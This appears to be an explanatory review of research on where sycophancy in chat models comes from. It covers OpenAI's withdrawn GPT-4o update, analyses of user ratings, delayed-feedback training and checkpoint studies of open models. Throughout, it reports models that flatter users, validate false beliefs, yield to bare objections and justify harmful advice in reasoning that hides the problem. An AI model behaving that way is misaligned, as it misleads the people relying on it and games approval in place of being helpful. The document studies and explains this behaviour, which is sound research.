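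The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in writing before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about why the model gave that advice. But it means a developer can't count on the reasoning to reveal the problem.

### What real thumbs ratings reward

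These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. Later work has tested parts of the experiment with real ratings instead of simulated ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements to Claude, or lead them to act against their own values. When a conversation risked distorting beliefs, the most common reason was that Claude had sycophantically validated what the user said.

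Flagged conversations of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so differences in how people rate conversations about, say, relationships and code don't fully explain it. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Such conversations are also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary use, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. That is still enough to matter if training can single out 2% of users, although Williams and colleagues didn't test shares anywhere near as small as 0.1%.

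The same study shows that a reward model doesn't necessarily favour the answers users prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into this kind of answer. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which an Anthropic reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best of up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of problematic ones. So the reward model didn't favour problematic answers, which users apparently preferred, but it didn't select against them either. Some of the answers counted as problematic were direct replies to a moral question, which is very different from endorsing a falsehood.

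### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update is the best-documented case of a company rewarding approval from real users and getting a more sycophantic model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. These included better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

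Ratings had probably influenced the model before this update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, mentions thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches models to behave. The update seems to have given the ratings more influence.

The new model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test messages, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users while others kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results over their impressions.

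The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the withdrawn model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

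For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

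The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy for its models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites those rules, and the company's public promises of rigorous measurement, to argue that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

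### Choosing a model by its popularity

Users' approval influenced this update twice, first as a reward during training and then in the choice of which version to release. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those usage patterns could include how often people regenerate an answer, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

Releasing the most popular of several candidates is much like best-of-N, except that the company picks a whole model instead of a single answer. A small preference for agreement can decide which model it picks. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one on 90% of messages. On the other 10%, the user believes something false, and the new version wins 60% of comparisons because it agrees more often. It then wins 51% of all comparisons. About 20,000 comparisons would normally be enough to detect such a lead, and ChatGPT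 had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company would see a small but statistically significant improvement, even though the only change was that the model corrected fewer mistakes.

People complained about HH almost as soon as it came out, even though users in the A/B test had liked it. The complaints came from the most vocal users, whose preferences may have differed from those of the people in the test. The same person may also enjoy each compliment but tire of them after a weekend. Comparing two answers can't detect that change, and an A/B test can detect it only if it runs for long enough.

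### How much the thumbs reward explains

In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated HH traced the problem to its training, which had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. On this reading, rewarding short-term approval was the main cause.

In its fuller account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes may have played a part. The thumbs reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

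OpenAI could help settle the matter by retraining the model without the thumbs reward, leaving everything else unchanged, and comparing the two versions. It has not published such an ablation.

The rollback was a crude substitute for this experiment, and its result was mixed. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those would include GG. The reward added in April can't explain sycophancy already present in March, though ratings could if GG's training had also relied heavily on them.

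Meta's experience makes the explanation based on thumbs ratings more believable. Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is exchanging pleasantries, and they compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also tended to approve the final answer rather than a clarifying question. A model that learns from these ratings will tend to give long answers instead of asking what the user meant.

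The thumbs reward therefore probably contributed to HH's sycophancy and may have been the main cause, but outsiders can't tell how large its share was. There is better evidence that users' approval helped get the model released despite some testers' doubts, whatever caused the sycophancy. OpenAI says it launched the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it.

### What OpenAI changed

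OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, which was to score answers to realistic messages for sycophancy and use the score as a reward in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If the same grader supplied the reward and measured the result, these figures may overstate the improvement. They still suggest that a developer can greatly reduce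 sycophancy by penalising it, whatever its cause.

OpenAI also used users' choices in a new way to train GPT-5's router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer. It trained the router continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred the responses, and measured correctness.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with people, and shared goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with that goal has a reason to make its model more agreeable again, although it could also attract users by making the model more useful.

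Public documents don't clearly show how things stood in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, has no section on sycophancy. It does report large gains in accuracy. In one test, which used conversations where users had flagged a factual error, the stronger of the two new models made about 60% fewer errors than its predecessor. This is a sensible use of feedback, because users only point to where the problems are, and a grader with web access decides what is true. But the test will miss falsehoods that users were happy with, since nobody flagged them.

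### Whether later feedback is more accurate

OpenAI hasn't published a definition of long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is getting better at measuring whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term. It also says OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. By that standard HH was a success, because people in the A/B test came back to it more often. Chai's experiment also raised retention, but no one checked whether the answers were true.

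A more promising idea is to ask people after they have seen the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested it with a shopping chatbot. The customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products has it. The researchers score the outcome as

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price with the feature}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product has it} \end{cases}$$

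Suppose that no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot says the cheapest one does and the customer is 90% convinced. The customer expects a score of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ from buying it, and is pleased with the service. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so a customer who rates the chatbot immediately will rate the lie higher. Once the television arrives, the lie has scored −1, which is worse than the honest answer's 0.

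Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on either immediate or delayed ratings. A larger Llama model played the customer and, for the delayed ratings, simulated what happened after the purchase. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because as long as it is kept separate from the conversation, the chatbot can't improve its rating by giving the customer false hopes. The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots.

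| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people were about equally happy with the two chatbots, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them. People's immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well they had done for the second chatbot, but not for the first. Ratings may therefore become less informative once a model has learned to get high ones.

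The benefit carried over to other subjects, though it was small for sycophancy. On a standard sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the model trained on delayed ratings scored 0.667.

In this experiment, the buyers found out for certain whether the product had the feature they needed. The delay helped only because it gave them time to get this information, which often doesn't happen in ordinary life. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot answers immediately and again when a related email arrived, about two days later on average. Of the 71 answers rated twice, accuracy ratings fell for 20, rose for 3 and stayed the same for 48. Trust fell more often than it rose, but this was the only statistically significant change among the five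 qualities tested, so it could be luck.

One participant in that study had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, until one of them explained that the policy had been repealed. Without that correction, the participant would presumably have remained satisfied with ChatGPT's answer.

The Claude ratings suggest that this is a common problem. Users gave ratings well below average to conversations in which they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because they already regretted it. One group had sent messages Claude drafted and felt the words weren't their own. But users who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, and most showed no regret even after acting on it.

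*Position* (2026) argues that AI companies should offer an optional mode that rewards later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. This would help with the messages but do little for people who never learn they were misled. It might reward the model for misleading them if that made them feel better.

The user with the cold is in this position, since they will probably recover and credit the amoxicillin. To learn from the outcome, they would also have to know that they'd have recovered just as quickly without the tablets. A simulator with some medical knowledge could supply that comparison, but the reward would then depend on that knowledge instead of the user's satisfaction.

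## Whether the habit of agreeing comes from preference training at all

Even if users' choices can make a model more agreeable, they may not be the main reason today's models agree so much. Models also learn from web pages, the example answers in supervised fine-tuning and AI judges, and a chat service may put notes about the user in front of every message. If a model already agrees with users' false beliefs before preference training, that training can't have started the habit.

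Most developers don't release the intermediate versions of their models, but a few open projects publish checkpoints, or copies saved after each stage of training. Researchers can use these to test the same model before and after preference training.

### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested every main checkpoint of three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They used three tests:

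- SycEval presses a false answer to a maths or medical question, sometimes with an invented journal article as support. The score is the share of right answers that become wrong.
- In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which side the model takes on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT, the test by Cheng and colleagues, measures how often advice validates users, avoids clear guidance or accepts their assumptions.

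| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
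| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

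The 92% figure, from Tülu 3 on the opinion test, is slightly too high because a model with no lean would score 50% rather than 0%. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later lean before preference training. OLMo 3's largest rise on the same test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers don't explain that rise.

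The combined ELEPHANT score also doesn't show some large changes. When people asked OLMo 3 about disputes in which Reddit users had judged them wrong, preference training raised the share of answers that validated them from 74% to 88% and the share that were indirect from 66% to 84%. But it lowered the share that accepted their framing from 88% to 71%. The combined score leaves out indirectness and framing for these disputes. Preference training evidently made OLMo 3 more soothing, but also more likely to question people's assumptions.

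### Looking for the source in the training data

To find out which data was responsible, Yang and colleagues first looked for a direction in each finished model's internal activity that corresponded to sycophancy. For each of 450 opinion questions, they recorded the activity for the answer that agreed with the user and for the one that didn't, then averaged the differences. Adding this direction to the model's activity raised an AI judge's sycophancy score from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, the score rose only from 27 to 28.

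They then measured how strongly samples from each training dataset activated the direction. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples from supervised fine-tuning. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets also came from supervised fine-tuning.

The direction may not measure sycophancy. Strengthening it made the models more likely to answer "Agree", even when siding with the user meant answering "Disagree". The highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consist of maths problems about named people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his three children to the pool, and contain nobody for the model to flatter. The researchers call a high score suggestive and don't treat it as proof of a cause.

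Comparing average scores also overlooks that preference training learns from the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, so warmth that both answers share has little effect. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data pushed the models along this direction, whatever it represents.

Yang and colleagues also scored 1,000 pairs of replies written by people on Reddit, where users had preferred one reply to the other. The preferred reply scored higher in about 52% of pairs, a lean about as slight as in the side-by-side picks. This is the only part of the study that involves choices by ordinary people. None of the three models used these pairs for preference training, according to the recipes the researchers list.

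### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

A model that changes its answer less often may have been more certain of it to begin with. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a claim from how firmly the model held its answer. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

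Let $\hat{a}$ be the answer the model prefers when nobody suggests one, and $x$ the answer that the sentence suggests. The model's lead is how far $\hat{a}$ is ahead of $x$:

$$\text{lead} = \ln p(\hat{a}) - \ln p(x)$$

The push is how much this lead shrinks when the suggestion is added. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. The right answer's lead is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$, so a push of 3 from the user's opinion is enough to change the answer. If further training raises the right answer to 99% and lowers the wrong one to 0.1%, the lead becomes 6.9 and the same push no longer changes the answer. The model now looks more independent, although it gives the user's opinion just as much weight.

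Yao and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Training after pretraining multiplied models' leads by 2 to 20, so the chat models changed their answers less often than the pretrained ones when the suggestion came with the question. The push didn't shrink in the same way. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset, and the finished model favored the same source as its pretrained version in 196 of 200 cases.

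The sentence "One of the listed options is B" makes models more likely to choose B. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, so part of the endorsement's effect does not come from deference.

The results were very different when the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models gave up at most 20% of their answers at nearly every level of firmness, though Qwen2.5 gave up more of its least firm answers. The finished chat models gave up over half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

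Naming an alternative changed answers even more often. When users replied "I think the answer is B", the trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question. Several models switched from their firmest answers almost as often as from their least firm ones, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence.

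Deferring to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to start in pretraining, while giving way to a bare objection appears later. This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions and that preference training made little difference. Others challenged chat models in conversation and found that later training made them give way more. Yao and colleagues argue that each group was right about the behaviour it measured.

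The distinction also makes sense of the high SycEval scores for pretrained models. Half of that test's false claims come before the question, and the others always name an alternative. But it still doesn't fit an earlier result from 2023, when the blogger nostalgebraist tried some of Perez's opinion questions on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

When the user with the cold regenerates a correction, they don't send an objection, so the new answer depends on how the model treats the belief in the original message. If they instead retry by insisting that antibiotics have always worked, the answer also depends on whether the model gives in to the objection. Training on regenerations would mainly change how a model answers a first message, and models already defer to users' claims in first messages before preference training begins.

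Yao and colleagues read only the model's choice of letter, so their results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

### Which later stage matters

Most of the change seems to begin in supervised fine-tuning. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact or a set of wrongly answered examples. In OLMo 2, the cues overturned 5.3% of correct answers after pretraining and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. By then, the internal directions associated with the cues were also close to those of the finished model.

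Gupta and colleagues found that for every 1,000 questions on which a chat model gave in to a suggested answer, its pretrained version gave in on only 2 to 40, in four of the five pairs tested. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that pretrained models were easier to sway with a claim in the prompt. The two teams used different prompts, which may explain the conflict, but neither has shown that it does. Gupta and colleagues also found a trace of the suggested answer in the pretrained models' internal activity, so these models may represent the user's belief without it changing their answers.

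Preference training then pushes different models in different directions. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model could answer, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, none of which named another answer. The table shows the results for conversations next to the SycEval scores.

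| Model | Researchers | Giving up right answers, before and after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Blank and colleagues | Rose from 12% to 32% |
| OLMo 3 | Yang and colleagues | Rose from 61% to 64% |
| OLMo 2 | Yao and colleagues | Rose |
| Tülu 3 | Blank and colleagues | Fell slightly |
| Tülu 3 | Yang and colleagues | Fell from 51% to 45% |
| Tülu 3 | Yao and colleagues | Fell |
| SmolLM3 | Yang and colleagues | Fell from 53% to 48% |

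The teams agree on the direction of change for each model that more than one of them tested. They disagree about the size of OLMo 3's increase, probably because SycEval applies much more pressure. OLMo 3 was already giving up most of its right answers on that test, so yielding more often to mild objections would barely change its score. A developer who used only SycEval could miss a near tripling of sycophancy when users express ordinary doubt.

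### Judges that reward support, and notes about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two other sources of agreement that don't require users to choose anything. One is an AI judge that scores answers during training against a rubric, a written list of what to reward.

Researchers had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The social harmony rubric had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that emphasised each of 20 values and, separately, with rubrics that favoured the opposite.

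After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for the models trained with the opposite rubric. The difference was 2.95 points, up from 0.34 points at step 10. Models trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of answers, so emphasising a value added only about 2 points. The difference between the emphasising and opposite rubrics was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

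This demonstrates what can go wrong, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to other models. The researchers had picked the 20 values from a list of 3,602 because they thought those values were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

The other source operates after training. Many chat services keep a profile of the user and give it to the model with each message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and sent them to 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Adding one paragraph about the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average.

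The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.4 points above the level without personal information.

Introducing profiles could therefore make a service's model more agreeable without any retraining, and users' feedback would not have caused the change. However, the experiment doesn't show why models respond to profiles this way, and they may have learned to do so partly from preference training.

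The profiles and users were synthetic, so the 7-point difference should not be taken as an estimate for real chat services. The user's attitude made a larger difference than the profile. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

### Who chose the preferred answers

Yang and colleagues conclude that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' decisions about training data. But people's choices were not what the preference training in their three models used. Blank and colleagues describe how the developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 made their preference pairs:

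- For about half of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer.
- For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those of 23 open models. Another 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.
- For Tülu 3, a GPT model judged all the pairs.

SmolLM3's pairs come from the Tülu 3 collection, according to Yang and colleagues' list of its data. The name of one of its two datasets suggests that the same large and tiny Qwen models wrote that dataset's answers. No user of a chat service chose between any of these answers. The results show how sycophancy changed when AI models supplied the preferences, but not how it would change if the preferences came from users' regenerations or answer choices. Yao and colleagues don't report who labelled the pairs for the other families they tested.

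OLMo 3 also shows that preference training can increase sycophancy without anyone preferring it. If model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the scores that best fit the labels are

$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the two models' chances of writing answer $y$. Training rewards whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. In Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, so becoming more like the large model and less like the tiny one meant giving way more.

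To check this, the researchers trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of models. The ratio between the two models' rates of giving way accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.76$). With the original Qwen pairs alone, the trained model gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were marked as preferred, it gave way 0.6% of the time.

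An AI judge found agreement in about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred just 11% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the behaviour didn't reduce it. A developer could therefore check every pair for inappropriate agreement, find that the labels favoured corrections, and still train a model that gives way to users more.

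This could happen with users' picks too. Arena's voters usually compare answers from two different models. If they prefer the stronger model for good reasons, and that model also gives in to users more easily, a model trained on their votes could pick up that habit. Regenerations carry less of this risk because the same model normally writes both answers, so picking the better one doesn't favor one model's habits over another's.

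### Where the habit starts and what strengthens it

Preference training can strengthen a habit of agreeing that the model already had. In the invented example about false beliefs, the model agrees 30% of the time before it learns anything from users, and training on their regenerations raises this to 72%. Even if the original 30% came entirely from web pages and example answers, users' choices would still be responsible for the rise.

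Users' choices have a larger effect on a model that already tends to agree before preference training. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, weak training on the same reward gap raises agreement about 21 times as much in a model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time as in one that starts at 1%. Reducing sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning would therefore also make a model less sensitive to a bias toward agreement in users' feedback.

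The stages are not fully separate either. Many of today's example answers come from models that already had preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this training could have influenced the open models through supervised fine-tuning, and they couldn't measure the effect. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both used examples from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. If users' feedback had made ChatGPT more agreeable, a model that imitated its answers could have become somewhat more agreeable too, without any preference training of its own.

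Preference training may indirectly influence even pretrained models. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 was the only pretrained model that followed misleading cues about as readily as a chat model. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but couldn't test it.

These open models also differ from commercial ones in size. Most of the evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models behind the big chat services. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a user's claim still had a similar effect. But Blank and colleagues trained only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether larger ones learn habits from preference pairs in the same way.

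The more important difference is what the companies train on. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update used users' thumbs ratings as a reward, but the recipes for the three open models did not. If users' regenerations shaped a commercial model as strongly as in the invented example, its score after supervised fine-tuning would be only 42% of its score after preference training (30% against 72%). In the open models, this ratio was never below 92%. A company that trains on its users' choices could calculate the ratio for its own model from checkpoints it already has.
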